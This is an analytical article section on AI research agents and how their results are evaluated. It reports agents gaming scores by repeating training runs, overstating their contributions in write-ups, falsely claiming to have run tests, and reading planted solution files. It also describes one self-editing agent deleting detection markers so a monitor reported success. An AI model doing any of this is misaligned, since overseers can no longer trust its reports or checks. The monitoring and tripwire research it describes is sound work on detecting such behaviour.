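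Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for GPUs and full internet access. The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1, both clear rejections. The personality agent picked its traits by hand. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

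Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. They rejected promising ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- They did not solve problems creatively. Their first ideas resembled the experts' own early ideas, but when an experiment failed or a reviewer objected, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better test.
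- They did not go back and start again. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction afterwards, although more than 100 hours remained.
- They managed time and money badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected it.
- They drifted away from their instructions. The personality agent planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

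The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the points that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. When an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool cannot be trusted on its own. Since both of the agents' papers deserved rejection, the experiment cannot show whether the stricter AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

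The human graders may also have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personality paper, said that it missed the point of his team's paper, but that he would leave this comment out of a real review. But the main criticisms do not depend on which approach a grader favours, because a circular measure is a flaw in either case.

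Two questions are a small sample. Some members of the core team also openly doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they designed the study or read the logs. To check whether the choice of model and software explained the poor results, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. GPT-5.6 Sol did better at finding real data that had changed over time, but it also ran tests that were too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its entire model budget in just over two days, most of it before settling on an approach.

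### What agents claimed and what they achieved

The research institute Epoch AI tried an open-ended task that still has a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the institute's InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can match an invention from a recent paper that the agent has never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of training a language model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to devise a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

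GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5 achieved none. A generous reading would give Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeating nearly identical training runs until one did well. The 15% figure compares the methods after similar training times and excludes the benefit of the repeats.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they could serve as a test of whether knowing the answer was enough. The table compares all four models' claims with what the researchers found.

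| Model | Claim in the write-up | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A new mechanism had improved the scores | A small gain, apparently from existing methods, with no mention of the repeated runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | A new mechanism had improved the scores | No real gain, and only a passing mention of the repeated runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | A method presented without reference to earlier work | The highest score of the four, from a partial copy of SDPO |
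| Claude Fable 5.1 | One change was the main novelty | That change contributed little to the score |

Neither of the newer models matched SDPO, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. Difficulty in carrying out a known idea well therefore also limited the results.

The logs show that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both recognised that repeating runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check all the work before relying on it, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

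Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant reward hacking, although GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both their study and InnovationEval. On the TabPFN question, it preregistered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative result. The results may differ because InnovationEval used a noisy score that the model could raise by trying again, while the TabPFN task required a paper that would satisfy a referee. This is only a guess, since the tasks and software also differed.

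Models released since then may do better at open-ended work, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What peer review can establish

Shadow evaluations require authors with an unpublished answer and several days for grading. People more often judge research through peer review, in which other researchers referee a paper for a conference or journal. Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, has tried peer review on papers written by its own system. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presents the first version of that system, which came with an automated reviewer. For the second version, the company used human referees.

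Sakana submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. An AI system had generated the ideas, run the experiments and written the papers. Review was double-blind, so authors and referees did not know each other's identities. According to Kirgis and colleagues, one of the three papers scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana then withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

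This result showed that an AI system could take a small project from idea to manuscript and satisfy a workshop's referees at least once. It did not establish that the findings were correct or important. Even for its main conference, NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Workshop papers also report more modest research than main-conference papers. Another company, Intology, reported that its Zochi system had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading venue for language research, though people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

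A single acceptance also depends on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. For example, if two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers and disagree on 25, each rejects about half of the papers the other accepts. Two committees that chose 25 papers at random would disagree on 37 or 38, so the reviewers did only somewhat better than chance.

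When reviews are noisy, a developer can get a paper accepted by submitting many. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 49% with three papers and 89% with ten. The optimiser's curse applies to referees as it does to test sets. An acceptance is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the rejections and any papers it discarded before submission.

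### The case against relying on people

People are too slow to evaluate most of what a research loop produces. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed an expert who knew the question and could spend days on it. In the speedrun, the maintainer reviewed ten changes, while GPT-5.5 alone had generated hundreds of variants.

People can also read only a small part of the record. In HackBench, a collection of gamed research runs from the same paper as AutoBenchmark, the typical log is over a million characters long and contains one offending command. A reviewer who reads only the final paper depends on the agent's account of what it did, and the write-ups in InnovationEval gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that achieved little. Poor presentation can also make good work look weak. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask their agents to rewrite the first drafts more accessibly,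 and both graders still complained that the prose hid what mattered, so a sound result might have received a low score too.

Better referees would not remove all the disagreement, because experts differ about what good research is. The researchers who ran the shadow evaluations, for example, disagreed about whether the agents had lacked creativity, lacked judgment or become stuck on their first idea.

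The main reply to these objections is that only people can revise the goal. The agent in Amazon's book project never questioned its metric. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, however, regularly changed their scoring rules, often because a result showed them something about the problem they had not thought to specify.

This reply is right about who has authority over the measure, but it understates what agents can do. Agents can sometimes improve a measure, as those in Arcadia Impact's backdoor experiment did. A model can also warn that a score has a loophole. But the people running the loop still have to decide whether a new measure serves their goal better, and they may not know until they have seen some results.

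Because people are slow, it makes sense to use their time on decisions that affect many later experiments, such as choosing the question or, as in Meta's experiment on training bugs, intervening when progress stalls.

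## Systems that rewrite themselves or their evaluators

A research loop can also modify the research agent itself. Each candidate is then a complete agent, and its score has to measure how well it does research. In a few recent systems, the search can also replace the evaluator.

### Agents that edit their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a practical version that instead tests each change on programming tasks.

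The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it, such as its prompts, tools and the rules for using them. The language model stays the same throughout. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it edit its own code. It scores the new agent on the programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The system picks high-scoring agents more often but keeps weaker ones too, because they may have strong descendants.

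Programming tasks suit this purpose because editing an agent requires programming, so an agent that gets better at the tasks should also get better at improving itself. During the search, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

Agents sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as a set of tests, when they had not, and the developers also tried to use the system to fix this. They added special markers to the agents' logs to detect false claims. One descendant removed the markers, against its instructions, so the detector reported success even though the fault remained. The agents could not change how the system managed the archive or chose parents, but their own code wrote the logs that the detector relied on.

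In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure decides what an agent should change next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code the agents can edit, so that the method could adapt to tasks other than programming. They then used procedures that had evolved on paper reviewing and robot control to build a grader for Olympiad mathematics. Within 50 steps, these procedures typically produced a grader with 63% accuracy, while the original procedure typically stayed at zero. Some of that gain reflects formatting, because the starting grader scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. The evaluation stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that hiding the test tasks prevents leaks but does not stop an agent from gaming the score it trains on.

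### AIDE²: public scores for the search, private scores for selection

Programming exercises measure research ability only indirectly. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, grade agents on research and development tasks. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and from much the same team as SpecBench. One turn of it works like this:

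1. An outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, and rewrites the best version so far.
2. The rewritten agent, running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, works on a fixed set of tasks. On each one it edits a program repeatedly and sees a public score for every attempt.
3. When it has spent a fixed sum of money on a task, it hands in one solution. The sum covers both the language model and the cost of running the programs.
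4. The system scores that solution on private data.
5. The average private score is the agent's grade. The rewrite replaces the best version only if its grade is higher.

If agent a hands in solution x̂ₜ for task t, and there are T tasks, the grade is

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

where rₜ is the private score for task t. An agent with private scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks gets a grade of 0.7, whatever its public scores were. In practice, the system runs each task several times and averages the results. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't raise its grade by simply spending more.

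The tasks involve training models, solving combinatorial problems like those in programming contests, and improving the code around other AI agents. Separating the two kinds of score made a difference, since about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best on the public scores.

In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which took two years of human work to build, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

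The winning grade is probably somewhat too high. It is the best of a hundred noisy grades, so it partly reflects luck, and differences of up to about 0.007 were small compared with the variation between runs. The outer agent also reads the private grades before proposing its next rewrite, so a little information about the private data enters the search each time.

For this reason, the results on four outside benchmarks matter more. ALE-Bench consists of hard optimisation problems, MLE-Bench of past Kaggle contests, and FML-Bench of machine-learning research tasks. In the fourth, the agent improves a physics-based weather model. The table gives average scores with standard errors, and higher is better in every column.

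| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version from step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

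The final version clearly beat the human-built agent on ALE-Bench. The two were level on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench was about the size of its standard error. The large gain on weather forecasting is the best sign that the improvements are general, because none of the selection tasks resembled it, but this evidence comes from only one task and three runs per agent. Both evolved versions found the same kind of change to the weather model's numerical method in every run, while the human-built agent found a comparable one in at most one run.

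The gains also carried over to other language models. With a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, the final version scored 1858 with Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting version scored 1796 with the much stronger Claude Fable 5. But on MLE-Bench, the final version made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which of the changes mattered. The starting version always worked on its highest-scoring program and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. Its prompts contain a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made them up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

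The final version contains a patch that stops one task's private scoring script from crashing on all its test cases whenever any one of them fails. Some of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may therefore come from this repair rather than from better research. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair would also have raised the agent's grade, so it is weak evidence of good conduct. The patch also shows that the agent's code could alter how its own private scoring ran.

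### Did self-improvement reduce reward hacking?

Selecting agents for high grades could produce agents that are good at gaming scores. To check for this, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up GPU kernels from KernelBench, a kind of task not used in the selection. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of a language model and two image models, testing 38 combinations of kernel and model. They counted a combination as reward hacking if the kernel had seemed more than 1.02 times as fast as the reference by itself but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup.

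The rate was 55% (21 of 38 combinations) for the starting version, 39% (15) for the version from step 47, 32% (12) for the final version and 39% (15) for the human-built agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is suggestive, but with only 38 combinations, the difference of three cases between the final version and the human-built agent could easily be chance.

Under this rule, only a kernel faster than the reference can count as a hack, so an agent could lower its hack rate just by finding fewer apparent speedups. The paper does not report how many kernels passed the 1.02 threshold, so this explanation remains possible. Like the rule in the team's earlier kernel study, this one may also count a genuine speedup of a minor operation as a hack.

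Srikanth and colleagues suggest that some safeguards in the final version may explain the fall, though they did not test them individually. The most likely cause is a reminder in every code-writing prompt that solutions will be scored on private data and that the model should prefer approaches that generalise. In the experiment on Quran recitation, memorised answers disappeared after the researchers added a similar warning, though they made other changes at the same time. Another safeguard, a penalty for scores that stand out from the other top scores, is an unlikely cause, because it never changed which solution the agent chose when the team replayed it on the outside benchmarks.

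The team says the loop never explicitly optimised for the fall. That is true of kernels, but the grade rewarded agents whose solutions held up on data the agents had not seen. Some of that effect could well carry over to a new kind of task.

### Do improved agents make better improvers?

The human-built agent did all the rewriting in the main run. For progress to accelerate, an improved agent would have to be better at improving agents than its predecessor. Srikanth and colleagues checked this with what they call an "ignition test". They started from the version at step 47 and did six runs of the outer loop, each 50 steps long. That version did the rewriting in three of the runs, and the human-built agent did it in the other three.

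The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, so the improved agent was no better by this measure. Its average reached that level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but individual runs varied too much to establish that it was faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would cost too much.

### Replacing the evaluator during the search

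AIDE² used the same tasks and scoring throughout. This requires a score that is usable from the start and can still separate good agents from better ones later in the run. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving just to keep up with competitors that are evolving too.

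Each candidate in this system is a workspace with several agents. Some do a task, such as writing papers, some evaluate the results, and one edits the code of all of them. The system chooses which workspace to build on using a rule from an earlier design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The rule pools a candidate's results with those of all its descendants. If a candidate passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, its value as a parent is 16/50, or 32%.

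If the search could change its evaluator at any moment, scores from different times would not be comparable, and an agent's score might rise only because the evaluator had become more lenient. The system therefore divides the run into periods, freezes the evaluator at the start of each one, and uses it to judge every candidate until the next checkpoint.

Meanwhile, it tests rival evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, which Iacob and colleagues call the anchor. For paper reviewers, the anchor is 100 real conference submissions, half of them accepted. For proof graders, it is 100 proofs with human grades. At the checkpoint, the system switches to the evaluator with the best score on the anchor, or keeps the current one if there is a tie.

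This comparison uses a deliberately cautious score. An evaluator with S right answers and F wrong ones gets the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. A reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 papers scores about 0.64. One that is right on 80 of 100 scores about 0.73 and would win, because the larger sample is stronger evidence.

When a new evaluator replaces an old one, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. Suppose a lenient reviewer had accepted 90 of an agent's 100 papers and its stricter successor has accepted 2 of 10. If the system pooled these results, the agent's acceptance rate would be 84%, and it would still look excellent. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new evaluator hardly changed the agents' ranking.

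Erasing scores creates a lot of extra judging, because the new evaluator has to score old work again. The system limits these repeat judgments by placing checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, doubling each time. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the last checkpoint comes after 8,192, and all the checkpoints together require at most 16,383 repeat judgments. If the evaluator could change after every evaluation, the run could require up to about 75 million.

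### The same papers before four reviewers

Paper writing has no automatic score, so a learned evaluator has to guide the search. Iacob and colleagues compared writers from their system with a writer from a baseline search whose evaluators stayed fixed. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers decided whether to accept them. The "all-round" writer comes from the workspace with the best average over all its roles, and the "specialist" from the one best at writing. The table also includes the reviewers' results on 100 real submissions that the search did not use.

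| | Sakana's reviewer | HyperAgents reviewer | Baseline search's reviewer | Red Queen reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, baseline writer | 1% | 12% | 64% | 10% | 21.8% |
| Accepted, Red Queen all-round writer | 2% | 43% | 81% | 29% | 38.8% |
| Accepted, Red Queen specialist writer | 5% | 40% | 86% | 31% | 40.5% |
| Accepted, real submissions | 13% | 25% | 45% | 32% | 28.8% |
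| Agreement with the real decisions | 63% | 73% | 88% | 80% | 76.0% |

The specialist's papers had an acceptance rate of 5% or 86%, depending on the reviewer. An average of such different verdicts is a poor measure of the papers' quality. It ranks them above real submissions to leading conferences, half of which were accepted, and that ranking is hard to believe.

The comparison between writers is more secure, since all four reviewers accepted more papers from the Red Queen writers than from the baseline. The size of the advantage is less certain. Iacob and colleagues report that the specialist's average acceptance rate was 1.86 times the baseline's. Without the Red Queen reviewer, which came from the same search as the Red Queen writers, the ratio falls to 1.70. The specialist also took about five times as much computation to find as the baseline writer. The all-round writer, which took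 about the same amount, had a ratio of 1.78.

The baseline search's reviewer agreed best with the real decisions, but it accepted AI-written papers between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as human ones. Its accuracy on human papers therefore did not guarantee accuracy on the papers the search produced. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score came from accepting the right human papers, a quarter from rejecting the right human papers, and a quarter from rejecting papers in this collection.

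The search then chose the Red Queen reviewer in the table, which accepts about 30% of the Red Queen writers' papers and 32% of real submissions. Iacob and colleagues regard this as correcting a bias. But equal rates are correct only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, and no person has read them to check. The method assumes that every paper in the collection deserved rejection.

### Weaker gains in proofs and programs

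The search had a more exact standard in proof writing, because expert graders mark Olympiad solutions out of 7. Iacob and colleagues had four provers attempt 20 problems and three AI graders mark each proof. One prover was IMO25, which people had designed specifically for Olympiad problems.

| Prover | Full marks, standard grader | Full marks, baseline search's grader | Full marks, Red Queen grader | Average mark |
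|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO25 (human-designed) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 4.07 |
| Baseline search | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3.73 |
| Red Queen all-round | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3.73 |
| Red Queen specialist | 8 | 9 | 12 | 4.33 |

The all-round prover did no better than the baseline. The specialist had the highest average mark, but its lead was smaller than the standard error of about 0.4. The three graders agreed on the number of full marks for every prover except the specialist, which got 12 from the grader that had evolved alongside it and 8 from the standard one. Without the Red Queen grader, the specialist's average is 4.03, below IMO25's 4.08.

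The Red Queen grader might still be right, since it agreed with human graders more often than the other two did on a separate set of proofs. But its unusually high scores for the agent it evolved with are also what one would expect if the agent had learned to satisfy that grader in particular. Human grades for the specialist's own proofs would settle the question.

Programs have tests, which make it possible to check what the evolving reviewer contributed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the Red Queen coder passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the baseline coder passed 21 (75.0%). On Polyglot, the Red Queen coder passed 119 of 166 tasks and the baseline coder passed 116.

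Iacob and colleagues attribute the DeepSWE gain to a code reviewer, which gave the search an additional signal by judging every program the coder wrote. Their own figures make this doubtful. By the time the system found its best coder, it had replaced the reviewer three times, and the reviewer's score on the anchor had risen from 0.03 to 0.22. But all the reviewers up to that point accepted over 90% of the programs that failed their tests, so they can hardly have guided the search. The final reviewer, which took over after the search had found its best coder, was the only one that rejected most failing programs, and it also rejected most of the correct ones.

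The gain may have come from the editing instead. Over 80% of the accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and the reviewer shared, so work on the reviewer could have improved the coder directly. A difference of two tasks could also be due to chance.

### Agents that design evaluators

The Red Queen system evolves evaluators by trial and error against a fixed set of answers. An agent might instead design an evaluator deliberately, as a researcher would. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) tests this ability by giving an agent a limited budget for experiments and assessing how well the agent chooses and develops a way to measure something. The limited budget forces the agent to make choices that human evaluators also face, such as whether to score many cases once or a few cases repeatedly.

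*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) introduces a related benchmark, AgentEvalBench, which is closer to everyday engineering. It contains 20 AI agents from real applications, with five test scenarios for each. The system under test gets an agent's code and records of its runs, and must write a program that evaluates the agent. Some requests name the quality to measure, such as whether the agent extracts medical terms correctly, while others ask only for an evaluation and leave the system to work out what matters. These open requests are closer to the problem in a research loop, where people often learn what they should have measured only after seeing the results.

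AutoBenchmark, Meta's experiment with agents that build benchmarks, showed that agents can depend heavily on human direction for this work. METR's researchers found none of the models' proposals for new evaluations useful. Benchmarks like these two could track whether that changes, but their builders must first define a good evaluator, and an agent optimising against that definition can exploit its gaps, as it can with any other evaluator.

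### Must evaluators improve along with the system?

In a blog post about their system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that the quality of the test limits how far an agent can improve itself. In a supporting experiment, they kept the reviewer fixed, and the writer eventually got all 75 of its validation papers accepted. From then on, the reviewer could not distinguish a good paper from a better one, so the search had no basis for selecting further improvements.

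But some fixed evaluators stay useful for longer. AIDE² was still finding improvements on a fixed set of tasks after 85 steps, and those improvements held up on other benchmarks. A score with no practical maximum, such as a program's speed, may stay informative much longer than an accept-or-reject verdict. When a fixed test saturates, people can stop the run and write a harder one, which is slow but lets them check whether the new test still measures what they want.

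The main danger in replacing evaluators automatically is that the standard can gradually drift away from anything people care about while every score goes up. This can happen if each new evaluator has to satisfy only the system's own judgment. The anchor is meant to prevent it. Iacob and colleagues prove that if each evaluator's estimated accuracy on the anchor is off by at most η, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate on the anchor than the evaluator it replaces. If η is 3 percentage points, for example, a replacement can be at most 6 points less accurate.

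This guarantee covers only the examples in the anchor. The DeepSWE reviewers improved on their anchor several times without becoming much better at judging the programs they were given. The anchor is also a test set, and choosing the best of many evaluators on 100 examples favours those that scored well by chance. The cautious score and the small number of checkpoints reduce that problem but don't eliminate it.

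The known answers may be poor too, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge. In the NeurIPS experiments on conference decisions, for example, a second committee accepted only about half of the papers that the first accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of its submissions, the second rejects about 83% of those that the first rejected. On a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, it would therefore agree with the first about 67% of the time. The baseline search's reviewer agreed with the real decisions 88% of the time, perhaps because the papers in the anchor were easier to judge. But the reviewer may also have learned to predict decisions from something other than quality, or its language model may have seen the published papers in training.

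A small reference set makes such problems worse. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolve a metric by combining simple detectors of particular defects, and train it to agree with a reference set of just ten items. If each item is judged simply right or wrong, a metric that is right 80% of the time will match all ten about 11% of the time, so a search over many metrics will soon find one that looks perfect but is not. The researchers guard against this by also favouring metrics that fit a consensus on unlabelled outputs, and by auditing the result on a second reference set that the search never uses. Because the metric consists of readable parts, a person can also inspect what it penalises.

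An evaluator can learn from an anchor only the distinctions that the anchor's answers already contain, even when those answers are accurate. Iacob and colleagues propose keeping the anchor as a safeguard and adding other objectives, such as the reward for rejecting AI-written papers. An evaluator can learn further distinctions from these objectives, but the anchor can't be used to check whether those distinctions are right.

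A more direct safeguard would be to have people judge a sample of the system's current output before each new evaluator takes over. This would test the evaluator on the work it will grade. In the DeepSWE run, the programs' test results provided this kind of check and exposed the lenient reviewers. For papers, only human readers could provide it. A run of 12,288 evaluations has 14 checkpoints, so sampling 20 papers at each would mean reading at most 280 papers. That is a lot of work, but far less than judging everything the search produces.

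## Detecting and discouraging gamed results

Two agents can get the same score in different ways. Terminal-Bench 3, a set of difficult computer tasks for agents, includes one in which the agent must work out which billing records belong to the same customer. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of this task that earned the same reward. One agent wrote a program to match the records, while the other found the answers online and copied them. The scoring program checked only the submitted answers, so it could not tell the runs apart.

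The difference is visible in the log, which records the agent's commands, their output and often its reasoning. Logs are long, so the parts that matter can be hard to find. Arcadia Impact's mid-run check-ins were one way to find them.

A reader of the log also needs to know what counts as cheating. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judges this by the evaluator's intent, so a solution can count as cheating even if the model broke no written rule. When CAISI searched its own evaluation logs in 2025, it found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successful cheating, which was fairly rare on most benchmarks. For example, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 software repair tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem.

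### HackBench: one command among hundreds

HackBench, which Li and colleagues at Meta built alongside AutoBenchmark, tests whether a language model can find the cheating in a full research log. The model, called the monitor, has to list the offending commands. The benchmark has 169 logs from 13 machine-learning research tasks, and every log contains a hack, such as inventing results, training on test data or leaving bad runs out of an average. The median log has 264 commands, and the median number of offending commands is one.

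Three measures describe how well it does. Precision is the share of flagged commands that really are offending, and recall is the share of offending commands that the monitor flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a log has four offending commands and the monitor flags five commands, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4 and its F1 is 0.67. If a log has only one offending command and the monitor flags it along with one legitimate command, that single false alarm lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

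The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 64.88 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a precision of 69.68 and a recall of 72.64. The average F1 is lower than both because Li and colleagues calculate F1 for each log before averaging. Muse Wonder, one of Meta's own models, scored 61.47, and the other six monitors scored below 53. The judges in *EvilGenie* did well on clear cases of cheating, but they were reading solutions to short programming problems.

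Only 41 of the logs contain hacks that agents committed unprompted. The team had GLM-5.2 insert hacks into the other 128 and change the later output to match. These insertions may be easier to find than real hacks because the agent's reasoning and later commands don't reflect them, or harder because the agent never wrote down a plan to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked the insertions, and people settled only the cases where the two disagreed.

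The natural hacks have a different bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol screened the logs for them. Any hack it missed is absent from the benchmark, which probably makes the monitors' recall look too high. HackBench also has no logs without hacks, so it can't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent.

### BenchShield: evidence from outside the log

An agent's log usually doesn't record which files reached the scoring program or where the final score came from. BenchShield records both from outside the agent's environment. It also checks each task for ways to cheat before any agent starts. It uses language models for questions that need judgment.

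To develop and test it, Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 logs, and three people reviewed each one. They found reward hacking in 314, or 69%. That figure is weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because 383 of the logs came from checks that Terminal-Bench 3's maintainers ran on their own tasks, and the Terminal-Bench team's review process includes deliberate "cheating agent runs". Zheng and colleagues say that their collection mixes spontaneous exploits with elicited ones.

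Another 55 logs came from a pool of 23,648 public runs on the SkillsBench benchmark, and 48 of those logs contained hacking. Those 48 are 0.2% of the pool, but the audit does not establish how many other runs were hacked.

The collection is more useful for studying how cheating happens. The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents had usually done legitimate work first, so inspecting only the start of a run would miss most of the cheating.

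Zheng and colleagues then tested BenchShield on 144 runs, which included honest work on safe tasks, honest work on tasks with a known weakness, and replays of known exploits. It reached a verdict on 126 runs and was right on 121 of those, or 96%. If the 18 runs without a verdict count as failures, its accuracy is 84%. BenchShield certified none of the exploits as clean, but it wrongly flagged 3 of the 50 honest runs on tasks with a known weakness.

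A language model that saw only the task, the log and the final result was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the hacked runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. Missing evidence alone should not make a detector worse than chance, so the model may also have used a different standard for cheating than the human reviewers did. The two detectors were tested on different samples, so the gap between 96% and 36% only roughly indicates how much the extra records help.

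Removing opportunities for gaming is often easier than detecting or discouraging it. Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the scoring program in a separate environment would have blocked between 82% and 95% of the ways to game the score in each of four categories, including reading hidden answers and altering the scorer. None of the six protections they examined would help if the scorer treats a crash as a pass, or if the test accepts unintended solutions.

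### Tripwires

Another way to detect cheating is to plant an opportunity and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden solutions and exploitable bugs to text games, along with code that registers any use of them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 computer tasks from an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Software records every time the agent opens one of those files, so no judge has to interpret the log.

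The resulting rates are lower bounds because the software detects only the planted hacks and counts an agent that cheats in any other way as honest.

This assumes that every recorded access is cheating, which is questionable when the agent has had no warning. The notice in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. An agent that searched the text of every file on the machine would presumably trigger the tripwire too.

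How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the opportunity it gets. When the team ran four of its models on two other benchmarks, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the tripwire tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere.

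In the text games, most models cheated more as the games got harder. Three models also played Wordle in series of ten games, with a memory of the earlier games in each series. Once a model had opened the file with the hidden solution, it almost always did so again. The researchers call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the model now knew where the file was.

### Does it help to tell agents not to cheat?

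Li and colleagues inserted most of the hacks in HackBench themselves because their agents rarely cheated in early trials when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. They don't report how often the agents cheated, and they could count only the hacks they found. The tripwire study of computer tasks systematically varied the warning and recorded every access to the planted files. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model opened them.

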